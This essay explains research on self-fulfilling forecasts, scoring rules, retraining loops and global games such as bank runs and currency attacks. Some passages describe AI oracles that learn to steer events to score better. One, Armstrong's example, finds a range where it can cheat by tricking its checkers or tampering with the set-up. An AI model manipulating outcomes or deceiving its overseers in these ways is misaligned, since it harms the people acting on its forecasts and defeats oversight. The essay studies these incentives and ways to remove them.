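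They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, of which 52 timed out. In the other 948, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as straight-line distance. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about that size. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was more than 0.138. The reactions were artificial and the forecaster knew them perfectly, so these numbers show how strong the incentive to misreport is, but are little evidence of how a real system would behave.

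Stuart Armstrong, who has proposed several designs for oracles, built a numerical example in which the oracle's forecast is a number between −5 and 5 and its loss is the squared error. Forecasts of −2 and 4 are self-fulfilling, because the average result equals the forecast. Results vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 1 after a forecast of −2 and 4 after a forecast of 4, so the average losses are 1 and 16. If the oracle announces −2.5, the result is always −3. The forecast is off by 0.5, but the loss is 0.25, which is lower than the average loss from either self-fulfilling forecast.

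Armstrong also included a narrow range around 2.5. Announcing a number in this range lets the oracle cheat without any loss, by tricking the people who check it or tampering with the set-up. An oracle that could announce only whole numbers never found the range. Another, with 101 values to choose from, tried them all, found the range, and from then on announced only numbers in it.

### Changing the rule

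For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the best report as accurate as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose stakes rise exponentially with the announced probability, so even a small error lowers the forecaster's score by more than steering could raise it. But to keep errors below about one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 1, the rule has to penalise a small error near two thirds more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. A system trained this way might learn almost nothing about events with even chances. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. Their rule also still favours whichever self-fulfilling forecast is at one end of the range.

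With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. A forecaster can shift probability between outcomes that matter little to its score, and people's reaction may change the chances of an outcome that matters more. While the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

Boeken and colleagues instead penalize the forecaster only for its error, not for the unpredictability of the event. This requires more than one outcome for each forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability for n similar banks that all respond to it in the same way. The scorer takes the squared gap between that probability and the share s of banks that failed, then subtracts s(1 − s)/(n − 1), an estimate of how much of the squared gap is due to chance. On average, the result exactly equals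 the forecaster's squared error, even with only two banks.

Every correct forecast then has an expected loss of zero. The forecaster has no reason to lie or to prefer certain default to a 10 per cent chance, but the score no longer selects among the self-fulfilling forecasts. The score would also be hard to use for a government, because a government does not default repeatedly under identical conditions.

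One could also pay a flat fee and punish misreporting when an audit uncovers it. Chan shows that this makes honest reporting the best strategy if the chance of getting caught rises suitably with the size of the lie. But the auditors need some independent knowledge of the true probability, and Chan doesn't know how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Competing forecasters

A forecaster can sometimes avoid influencing its own target by making the forecast conditional on what people do in response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No single prediction is correct for these patients, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70 per cent, the closest number to 90 that doesn't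 trigger the extra care.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment. The correct answers are 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, whatever the forecaster announces, but the hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. If the forecaster falsely says that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds the care and the forecaster's loss is 0.09. If both forecasts are correct, the patient receives the care, but the loss is 0.16 because the outcome is less certain at a 20 per cent risk than at 90 per cent.

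Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Anything that makes the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment. For each treatment, the hospital also has to act on the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster says 95 per cent for extra care and the other honestly says 20, the hospital provides the care, and the dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 0.56 greater than the honest one's. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would have chosen if it knew the truth, and receives honest forecasts for that action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this.

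Hudson trained models to take account of their effect on the decision in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring could also remove manipulation a model had already learned.

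The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that knew more than its rival about one treatment could gain by steering the hospital towards it. The proof also assumes that the forecasts influence events only through one decision maker's choice among listed actions. A bank run or a debt crisis has thousands of decision makers, and they react to the forecast itself.

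Zero-sum scoring alone doesn't settle which self-fulfilling forecast the public hears. Suppose lenders in the debt example average the announcements of two competing forecasters. If both announce 0.1, one of them can switch to 0.5. The average becomes 0.3, which is enough to raise the true chance of default to 0.5, so the forecaster that switched is exactly right and its rival is wrong. If both announce 0.5, one can gain by switching to 1, and if both announce 1, one can gain by switching to 0.1. None of the three forecasts is stable under this competition, and each forecaster has a reason to steer events so that its rival is wrong.

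Conditional forecasts would help if the central bank asked what would happen with and without a guarantee of the government's debt. A strong enough guarantee leaves only one correct forecast, and the bank could choose to offer the guarantee for that reason. Without the guarantee, there may still be several correct forecasts, and the competition does not determine which one the forecasters will give.

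### Which training methods reward influence

All this assumes a forecaster that tries to improve its score by changing events. One might object that a system trained on historical records would never learn to do this. Its answers during training could not affect outcomes that had already happened, so it could score well only by predicting accurately.

The objection is right about what such training rewards, but it is less clear what the system will do once people start acting on its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that the records contain no examples of this, so they are equally consistent with a system that ignores its own influence and one that exploits it. Hudson adds that a model may learn to search for the answer with the best expected score. During training that answer is always the honest one, but the same search could find a manipulative answer once the model's forecasts begin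 to affect outcomes. Nobody has shown that this happens by default. Even a system that ignores its influence when choosing an answer may arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast if it knows enough about the world to predict how people will respond to the forecast.

If training continues after the forecasts are public, the training method makes a large difference. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish methods that treat each outcome as given from methods that credit the forecaster for changing it.

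| Training method | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|
| Fit the model to historical records | No |
| Publish forecasts and adjust the model towards each observed outcome, treating that outcome as given | No |
| Publish varied forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, as in policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Learn what score each possible announcement earns, then announce the best | Yes |
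| Estimate how announcements change outcomes and include this effect when improving the score | Yes |
| Run several models or training procedures on published forecasts and keep the one with the best total score | Yes |

Suppose a model starts by forecasting a 10 per cent chance of default in the debt example. If its developers adjust it towards the outcomes they observe, its forecast stays the same, because about one in ten of those outcomes is a default. With reinforcement learning, the model may occasionally try a forecast above 60 per cent. Lending then stops, the default follows, and the model scores better than it normally does, so training makes such forecasts more common. If the model tries only small variations around 10 per cent, it never triggers a crisis and its forecast stays where it was.

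The four methods marked "Yes" reward influence only if people act on the forecasts during training. Reinforcement learning on sealed forecasts rewards plain accuracy, because they cannot affect the result. Selection between models is harder to notice, since it can reward influence even when each model's own training does not. Hudson lists economic competition as a possible cause. If customers keep only the forecaster with the best record, a forecaster whose announcements happen to make events more predictable will tend to survive, whether or not anyone designed it to.

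## What repeated retraining selects

When a forecasting model goes out of date, its developers usually refit it to recent results and publish new forecasts. If people act on the forecasts, they influence the results used for the next refit. This training doesn't reward the model for influencing outcomes, but repeating it can still lead to one self-fulfilling forecast instead of another, even though nobody has compared the two.

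A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the outcomes it has brought about leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate never give a reason to replace them. For a single probability, refitting under a strictly proper scoring rule means announcing the frequency that the last announcement produced, so each forecast p is followed by g(p), and the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones. To be stable, a model with many inputs and a restricted form need only fit its own data better than other models of the same form, and that fit may still be poor.

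Whether repeated retraining converges depends on how much the data change when the model changes. If this sensitivity is below γ/β, only one model is stable. Let ρ be the sensitivity divided by that limit. When ρ is less than one, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten refits shrink the distance about a thousandfold, while at ρ = 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 refits. For a single probability under the Brier score, ρ is the steepest slope of g.

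Strategic complementarity tends to raise the slope above one, because depositors react both to the forecast and to one another's likely reactions. In the regime-change game, the slope is infinite where the forecast passes c. The convergence theorem requires a slope below one everywhere, which allows only one fixed point, so it doesn't cover cases with several outcomes to select from.

### The starting forecast

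In the debt example, the loop settles after one refit. Starting forecasts up to about 0.286 lead to 0.1, those between about 0.286 and 0.6 lead to 0.5, and higher ones lead to certain default. If a developer picked the starting forecast at random between 0 and 1, certain default would be the most likely result, with a 40 per cent chance.

A temporary scare can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose the forecaster covers enough similar governments to measure default rates accurately, and has announced 0.1 for years. A data error then leads it to announce 0.35 once. Lenders ask for a repayment of 1.54, and half of the governments default. The developers correct the error, but the new defaults are real, so the next refit and every later one give 0.5, even though the governments' underlying finances have not changed. Only a forecast below 0.286 would bring back the lower default rate, and that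 forecast would contradict the latest data.

Training on a longer history offers some protection. If the developers weight all past years equally when fitting the model, and the default rate was 0.1 for 20 years, one year at 0.5 raises the average only to about 0.12. The next forecast is low enough to restore calm. The default rate would have to stay at 0.5 for 18 years to move the forecast out of the lowest range. The longer history would also slow the recovery from a long crisis.

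Small samples make the loop less stable. Suppose there are only ten governments, which default independently, and the developers refit each year to that year's results alone. When the true rate is 0.1, three or more governments default in about 7 per cent of years, which is enough to push the next forecast into the middle range. When the true rate is 0.5, seven or more default in 17 per cent of years, and the forecast then passes 0.6. After that every government defaults every year, so no later sample can bring the forecast down. Starting from 0.1, reaching this state takes about 25 years on average. With 50 governments, the chance of leaving 0.1 in a given year is below one in 10,000. Sampling noise favours the same forecast that a score-maximizing forecaster would choose, but it does so because that forecast is the only one that chance results can't change.

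The range of starting forecasts that leads to an outcome need not depend on how good the outcome is. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a group avoids losses only if enough members cooperate, each at some personal cost. A member who trusts the forecast cooperates only if the group appears to be exactly one cooperator short. Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 cooperators. If the forecast names exactly 50 people, each of them expects 49 others to cooperate and does so too, while the rest see that their cooperation is not needed. After any other starting forecast, cooperation disappears within two refits, and the forecast "nobody will cooperate" is then perfectly accurate. If a coin toss decides each person's initial forecast, the chance of naming exactly 50 is 8 per cent.

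This version assumes that everyone trusts the forecaster completely. Góis and colleagues also let trust fall after wrong predictions, and trained a predictor to encourage cooperation. That predictor made the group better off but was less accurate.

### Training without credit for influence

Developers can refit a model in small steps instead of all at once. To avoid giving it credit for its influence on the resulting probability q = g(p), they can use a stop-gradient, an instruction in the training software to treat q as a constant when calculating the next adjustment. The slope of the average Brier loss is then 2(p − q), and each step moves the forecast a little towards the outcome it has just produced:

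new p = p − 2η(p − g(p)),

where η sets the size of the step. The adjustment is zero exactly when p = g(p). The event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), has no effect on it.

Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that sufficiently small steps from a nearby forecast converge to any fixed point where the slope of g is below one. In the startup example, these fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9. Small steps converge even where g falls so steeply, as it may for road traffic, that full refits would overshoot by more each time. When g rises throughout, as in the debt and startup examples, small steps and full refits from the same starting forecast converge to the same fixed point.

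Treutlein and Hudson prefer this training to rewarding the score directly, because the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose among fixed points to suit a goal of its own. They think it could be safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if a fixed point chosen more or less at random would probably be safe. Neither condition holds in the debt example.

A forecaster might also drift to a fixed point without retraining. Suppose officials ask an AI system the same question every morning, and it reads the previous day's news, including its own forecast and people's response. Each forecast accounts for the effect of the previous one, so the announcements run p, g(p), g(g(p)) and so on, as they do under retraining. Two systems that read each other's forecasts could do the same even if neither had a representation of itself.

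A system could also go through these steps internally. Suppose it predicts by drafting scenarios and discarding implausible ones, and it has learned that some widely read forecaster is nearly always right. It will discard scenarios in which that forecaster is wrong, leaving those with self-fulfilling forecasts. The scenario it reports may depend on the order in which it drafted them. This argument assumes a particular way of searching, but it doesn't assume that the system wants anything. The search might also find no consistent scenario.

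### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

Fixed points can also be poor forecasts by the usual measure of accuracy. Perdomo studied a demanding standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average overall, within many groups of people, and at each level of the forecast. His forecaster meets this standard efficiently. It runs an algorithm that corrects itself after every case, and it makes each new forecast with a randomly chosen past version of that algorithm. With n cases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however people react. For yes-or-no events, the forecasts are also performatively stable, meaning that no rival in a chosen set of models would have done better on the data the forecasts produced.

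Perdomo then gives an example in which such forecasts are nearly useless. An event's true probability is always one percentage point closer to one half than the announced probability. A forecaster who announces 0 produces a true probability of 0.01 and an average Brier loss of 0.01. Refitting raises the announcement to 0.01, then 0.02, and after 50 refits it reaches 0.50, then keeps switching between 0.50 and 0.51. By then the average loss has risen to about 0.25. Each refit was a reasonable response to the latest data, but together they made an almost certain outcome about as likely as not. The final forecasts are valid, but they explain none of the variation in what happens.

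Announcing 1 would also have produced a loss of 0.01, but it would have made the event almost certain to happen rather than almost certain not to. Perdomo's comparison is about predictability, but people affected by the event may care much more about which outcome occurs.

### Hard cases and mixtures of models

Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a forecast. On the road that jams whenever the announced chance of a jam is below one half, refitting to the latest day makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analysed a market in which outcomes move against the combined predictions of several learners. The market has only one stable point, which the learners reach if their learning rates are small enough for their combined influence. Otherwise, the forecasts can become chaotic, and two almost identical starting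 points may lead to very different sequences.

Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above one. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Its hardest members include finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. With a permitted error of 0.001, the problem is this hard at a ρ of about 1.07. In the worst case, any method that learns only by refitting needs exponentially many refits.

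These results concern models with many parameters. For a single probability with a continuous reaction, a forecaster can announce the midpoint of the range, see whether the result is higher or lower than announced, keep the half that must contain a fixed point, and repeat. If it can measure each result exactly, seven announcements locate a fixed point to within one percentage point. For the startup, this search leads to the fixed point at 0.1.

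Developers can avoid the hardness by using a mixture, which means drawing a model at random from a collection each time they need a forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, build the collection from the successive versions produced by a no-regret learning method, whose average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model in hindsight. Common forms of gradient descent qualify, and so does refitting to the whole history under suitable losses. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture is stable however people react. In the road example, refitting to the whole history gives forecasts of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approach one half while the road jams every other day.

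Developers may still have to publish too many models along the way. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that needs roughly d log(1/ε) releases, where d is the number of parameters and ε the permitted error. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of releases with this method, but multiplies it by at least about a hundred with the earlier approach. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required.

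Stability is a weaker condition for a mixture than for a single forecast, because a mixture only has to beat every fixed model on the pooled data. In the debt example, a forecaster who announces 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an average Brier loss of 0.05. Across those cases 55 per cent of governments default, so any constant forecast would have a loss of at least 0.2475. The mixture is therefore stable, even though the forecast of 0 is false and the forecast of 1 makes every government it covers default. If ρ is at most one, Farina and Perdomo's newer method produces mixtures that developers can average into a single stable model. Averaging can fail when people react more strongly. For example, the average of the self-fulfilling forecasts 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, but announcing 0.55 produces a default rate of 0.5.

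### Calibrated public forecasts and equilibrium

Game theorists reached a related result about players who trust a forecaster with a good record. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever happens. They also showed that if players in a repeated game respond as well as they can to calibrated forecasts of one another's actions, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. For example, players might switch between two ordinary equilibria according to a public coin toss.

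This guarantee fails if people see the forecast before they act, because they can behave like the drivers on the road and make every forecast wrong by at least half. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, relax the test by pooling nearby forecasts, so that 49.99 and 50.01 per cent count together. In the road example, a forecaster can then pass by alternating between those two numbers. They construct a method that passes the relaxed test without randomizing, even if everyone knows the forecast in advance.

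Suppose people's reaction g is fixed and continuous. Whenever the forecast is close to some value c, the outcome is close to g(c), and so is the average outcome over those occasions. If the forecaster is calibrated, that average must also be close to c, so nearly all of its forecasts must be close to self-fulfilling.

In a game, the forecast covers what every player will do, and g gives the players' best responses to it, smoothed slightly to make them continuous. A fixed point is then approximately a Nash equilibrium, and play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period. Kakade and Foster proved an earlier version of this in 2004. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain that the result depends on forecasts staying calibrated even when players know them before acting. With Foster and Vohra's randomized forecasts, only the long-run average of play approaches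 an equilibrium, and it is a correlated equilibrium, not necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

Calibration doesn't determine which equilibrium is reached. The startup's oracle would be perfectly calibrated if it announced 0.1 every year, 0.9 every year, or switched between them. Treutlein and Hudson also note that a no-regret forecaster may move back and forth between fixed points. The outcome depends on the calibration method and its past errors. Foster and Hart call their method "backcasting" because each forecast is chosen so that its error will tend to offset earlier ones, rather than to predict what will happen.

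Perdomo's worked examples use a calibration algorithm called K29, which shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Before each announcement, K29 adds up its past errors, weighted by how the earlier forecasts compare with the one it is considering. If the total for a forecast of 1 is zero or more, it announces 1. The total starts at zero because there are no past errors, so the first announcement is always 1. In the debt example, lenders then refuse to lend and the government defaults, as forecast. The total therefore stays at zero, and K29 announces certain default every time.

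## How small private differences in information leave one outcome

A forecaster can choose between "it will fall" and "it will survive" only if its readers would make either forecast come true. In the regime-change game, they would do so for any θ between 0 and 1. But the game assumes that everyone knows θ exactly, an assumption Morris and Shin object to. Real depositors read different newspapers, and two traders can read the same report and form slightly different views. Even very small differences like these can leave the forecaster with only one correct announcement.

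The method comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), which studied two players who each have two actions. In a global game, each player sees a private signal x = θ + error. Players know how large the errors tend to be, but not what signals the others received. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the idea to many currency traders, partly because models with several outcomes could not explain when attacks happen. By most accounts, the European exchange-rate system had been open to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Those models could not explain why traders waited if an attack would have worked on any day in that time.

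### Reasoning inwards from the extremes

Suppose attacking costs c = 0.3. Before anyone receives a signal, θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1. Each person's signal is wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

Attacking is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the status quo has at least a 30 per cent chance of falling. Someone with a signal of 0.02 knows that θ lies between −0.03 and 0.07. There is a 30 per cent chance that θ is below zero, in which case the status quo falls even if nobody attacks. Everyone with a signal below 0.02 therefore attacks, whatever they expect the others to do.

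Other people can work out that everyone with a signal below 0.02 will attack. If θ is 0.064, about 6.4 per cent of the crowd have such signals, and their attack is just large enough to succeed. So the status quo falls whenever θ is 0.064 or less. That makes attacking worthwhile for people with signals up to 0.084. Their attacks bring down a slightly stronger status quo, and the same reasoning then repeats.

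The same reasoning applies starting from the highest signals. Nobody with a signal above 1.02 attacks, because even if everybody else did, the chance of success would be less than 30 per cent. Without those people, an attack must fail whenever θ is above 0.973, which discourages people with slightly lower signals.

| Rounds of reasoning | Certain to fall if θ is at most | Certain to survive if θ is above |
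|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.430 | 0.816 |
| 20 | 0.596 | 0.745 |
| 45 | 0.690 | 0.704 |

Game theorists call this iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round removes any behaviour that can't be anyone's best choice given what is still possible. Here the two bounds converge to 0.7, leaving only one pattern of behaviour. The argument works even if the extreme values of θ are very unlikely, because it uses them only as starting points.

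Values of θ below zero matter even to a person with a signal of 0.6, who knows they are impossible. Morris and Shin explain this by counting layers of knowledge. If errors are at most 0.05, this person knows that θ is above zero, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on for six layers. The seventh layer fails because two people's signals can differ by 0.1, so each further layer lowers the guaranteed minimum of θ by 0.1. Some layer fails however small the errors are, so it is never common knowledge that the status quo could survive.

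### The threshold at 1 − c

A shorter way to find the threshold is to suppose that everyone attacks if their signal is below some cutoff, and to consider a person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. This person can't tell whether their error was high or low compared with other people's. So to them, the share of people who have lower signals, and therefore attack, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

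The attack succeeds if that share is at least θ. When errors are small, the person at the cutoff knows θ almost exactly, so they put the chance of success at 1 − θ. They are indifferent between attacking and staying out when this equals the cost:

1 − θ = c, or θ = 1 − c.

The status quo survives only if its strength, θ, is above 1 − c, where c is the cost of attacking. With c = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7. A currency with a strength of 0.6 could withstand an attack by 59 per cent of traders, but it falls because nearly all of them attack. With c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5 and the same currency survives. When everyone knew θ exactly, neither the cost of attacking nor the strength of the currency within the critical range affected which forecasts were correct. Both matter once traders have slightly different private information, so a nearly safe government is no longer as exposed as one close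 to collapse.

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper gave a different formula for the threshold because they wrongly assumed that the trader at the cutoff thinks collapse and survival equally likely. They correct the mistake in *Global Games* (2000) and thank Heinemann for pointing it out. The error affected their conclusions about policy. Under the corrected formula, unlike the old one, the amount of money speculators have still matters when signals are precise, because more money lets a smaller share of them break the currency. Extra reserves help because they raise that share. In the limit of very small signal errors, reserves work entirely by making each trader less confident that the others will attack.

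Private signals also make the effects of other policies definite. In the earlier bank model, a 10 per cent withdrawal fee moved the range of returns with two possible outcomes. Morris and Shin find that with private signals, the threshold is in the middle of that range. The fee lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.39, so banks with returns between those values no longer suffer runs.

A forecaster that knows θ and c can only report which side of the threshold θ is on. If it knows θ less exactly, it reports a probability. Suppose c is 0.3 and the forecaster can tell only that θ lies between 0.55 and 0.75, with every value equally likely. The correct forecast of collapse is then 75 per cent, whether the forecaster wants a high score, retrains every year or tells the truth. An announcement that contains no news about θ can't change the outcome, because the elimination argument works whatever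 people have heard. But an announcement that gives the public accurate information about θ can make several outcomes possible again.

Applying the rule to a real case requires more accurate measurements than the historical record usually contains. With c = 0.5, the rule predicts that Mexico survives if we use the first-quarter estimate of its θ, about 0.8, but defaults if we use the full-year estimate, about 0.28.

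### Risk dominance

In Carlsson and van Damme's example, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. Staying out pays nothing. If both players know that θ is, say, 0.4, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. If each player instead observes θ with a small private error, each invests only if the value they observe is above one half.

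This matches risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed for choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better choice against a player who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a player, investing has an expected payoff of θ − ½, so it is risk dominant when θ is above ½. With a crowd, the corresponding test is whether an action is best when every share of attackers is equally likely, which again gives a threshold of 1 − c.

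The risk-dominant outcome is not always the best one. At θ = 0.4, each player would gain 0.4 if both invested, but neither invests. When players have private information, the forecaster can no longer choose between a good outcome and a bad one, and the one that remains may be the bad one.

### What changes for bank runs

The elimination argument works only if attacking becomes more attractive whenever more people attack. For banks, this holds only up to a point. The bank with 100 depositors can pay 80 of them by selling all its loans. Until 80 have withdrawn, each extra withdrawal makes waiting less attractive. After that, those who wait get nothing, and each extra person in the queue lowers the chance of getting paid. The incentive to run is therefore strongest when just enough people run to exhaust the bank's money, and weaker when everybody runs.

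Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, gave a proof with a weaker condition on depositors' incentives. Running has to become more attractive as more depositors run, but only while waiting is still the better choice. However, they also assume that the errors in depositors' private information are equally likely to take any value within a fixed range.

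Goldstein and Pauzner also had to add an upper extreme, where conditions are so good that a depositor does best to wait whatever others do. Ordinarily no signal is good enough for that, because depositors will withdraw from even an excellent bank if everyone else does. Goldstein and Pauzner therefore assume that under the very best conditions the bank's loans pay in full even if it calls them in early. A rich outsider who would buy an obviously sound bank would serve the same purpose. Without an upper extreme, several equilibria remain, although Goldstein and Pauzner give reasons to expect the same one as with it.

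In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a run happens if θ, here the state of the economy, is below a threshold. Since θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is also the probability of a run. The threshold depends on how much the bank promises to people who withdraw early. Suppose a fifth of depositors need cash, and the bank's loans return 1 per unit if sold early. If held, they pay 4 per unit with probability θ and otherwise nothing. If we ignore depositors' dislike of risk, the model's formula gives these results.

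| Promised early payment | Chance of a run | Part of that chance due to panic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | None |
| 1.05 | 32% | 6 points |
| 1.10 | 39% | 11 points |
| 1.25 | 60% | 27 points |

The last column covers cases in which patient depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay, so these runs are still self-fulfilling. The state of the economy triggers them by determining what depositors expect of one another. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that a bank should normally accept some risk of panic, because people value early access to their money, but promise less than it would if runs were impossible.

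When everyone knew that the loans of the bank with 100 depositors pay 1.3, forecasts of 20 per cent and 100 per cent withdrawals were both correct. If depositors have slightly different information about the loans, and we again ignore their dislike of risk, they stay only if the loans pay more than about 1.93, so at 1.3 the only correct forecast is a run. The bank is vulnerable because its loans lose a fifth of their value when sold early. The calculation leaves out the emergency borrowing and temporary closures that saved many American banks.

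### When other doubts select other outcomes

Small private errors are only one way to relax the assumption that everyone knows θ. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that other equally small changes in beliefs can select other outcomes. They illustrate this with a game Ariel Rubinstein devised, in which two players face the investment decision above and θ is 0.4.

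Both players initially believe that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and at −0.4 investing always loses money. Only the first player sees θ. When it is 0.4, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's, which replies automatically, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message has an even chance of getting lost.

If the second player receives no message, there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4, so the second player stays out. If the first player sends a message and gets no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that it never arrived and that the second player is staying out. Investing would earn at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, so the first player stays out too. The same odds apply after every later message, so neither player ever invests, even after a hundred messages have arrived.

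If the other possible value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, investing always pays at that value, so a second player who hears nothing invests. A first player who gets no reply then expects at least 0.4 − 0.33 from investing and also invests. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so both players always invest. After a hundred messages, the players in both versions know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred layers. A forecaster who examined only those layers couldn't tell the two versions apart, even though their outcomes are opposite.

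Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. If each action would be best in some conceivable circumstances whatever others did, then for any action that survives elimination in the original game, some small change in beliefs makes it the only survivor. For a bank, the outcome might depend on whether the most remote possibility depositors consider is that the bank is insolvent or that the government will rescue everyone. A forecaster would find this very hard to observe.

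One reply is that the version in which both players invest changes the game substantially, because it starts with an even chance that θ is 1.2. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require the original payoffs to be almost certain from the start, and under that condition nearby games can select the risk-dominant outcome but not the other one. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where we know how people got their information, but think that in many real situations we don't. A forecaster with long records of similar banks may come closer to knowing this than one dealing with a single government.

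Penta (2013) objects that Weinstein and Yildiz's result requires dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, if it is common knowledge among depositors that no government will rescue their bank, no chain of reasoning can start from a rescue.

### The shape of the errors and the depth of the reasoning

In games with two actions and the same payoffs for everyone, the threshold does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin work through a case with three players, two of whom have far better information than the third, and find that all three have the usual threshold. Richer games may still have only one outcome, but that outcome can depend on the exact distribution of the errors. This can happen with two players who have four actions each. It also happens in a currency attack with one large trader among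 many small ones, where the outcome depends on who has the better information.

The regime-change game is therefore a favourable case. In the debt example, lenders also set an interest rate, so their choice does not reduce to two actions and the 1 − c rule does not apply directly.

A more obvious difficulty is that the argument takes many rounds of reasoning, and hardly anyone reasons this way about a bank account. In the example with errors of up to 0.05, it takes 45 rounds to bring the lower bound within 0.01 of the threshold. With errors of up to 0.005, it takes 427 rounds, because each round moves the bound less when signals are more precise.

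Morris and Shin answer that people can reach the same decision with a simple rule. Each person estimates θ from their own signal, assumes that every share of attackers is equally likely, and chooses the best action on that basis. In the regime-change game, this means attacking if the signal is below 1 − c, which matches the result of the full elimination when errors are small. A crowd could also reach this result by trial and error. If people respond to what their neighbours did last time, behaviour can spread from the few who have a clear reason to act, following much the same steps as the elimination.

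Both replies show that people could reach the threshold without long chains of reasoning, but experiments are needed to tell whether they do. The possibility that some people reason less deeply may also allow more than one outcome, which is the theme of *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018).

### Private sunspots, hidden defenders and scouting

In the standard argument, people disagree slightly about θ. They might instead agree about θ but disagree about a sunspot, a random event unrelated to it. If everyone sees the same sunspot, a run can have any probability, because people may agree to run on any set of days. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026) report in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* that Mitkov showed in 2025 that private sunspots, which each person observes separately, can leave only one possible probability of coordination, even when nobody is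 uncertain about fundamentals. The forecaster would then have one probability to report, but the outcome would still be uncertain. In an earlier model of bank runs, noisy private sunspot signals also made partial runs possible, in which only some depositors panic.

Lukyanov and Yosifov's own model gives the opposite result. It adds a large investor who wants the currency to hold and can secretly pay to defend it. This defender acts only when its signal is in a middle range, because a very weak currency can't be saved and a strong one doesn't need help. If traders expect a defence, they attack only on worse signals. That widens the range of θ in which a defence would decide the outcome, which makes the defender more willing to act.

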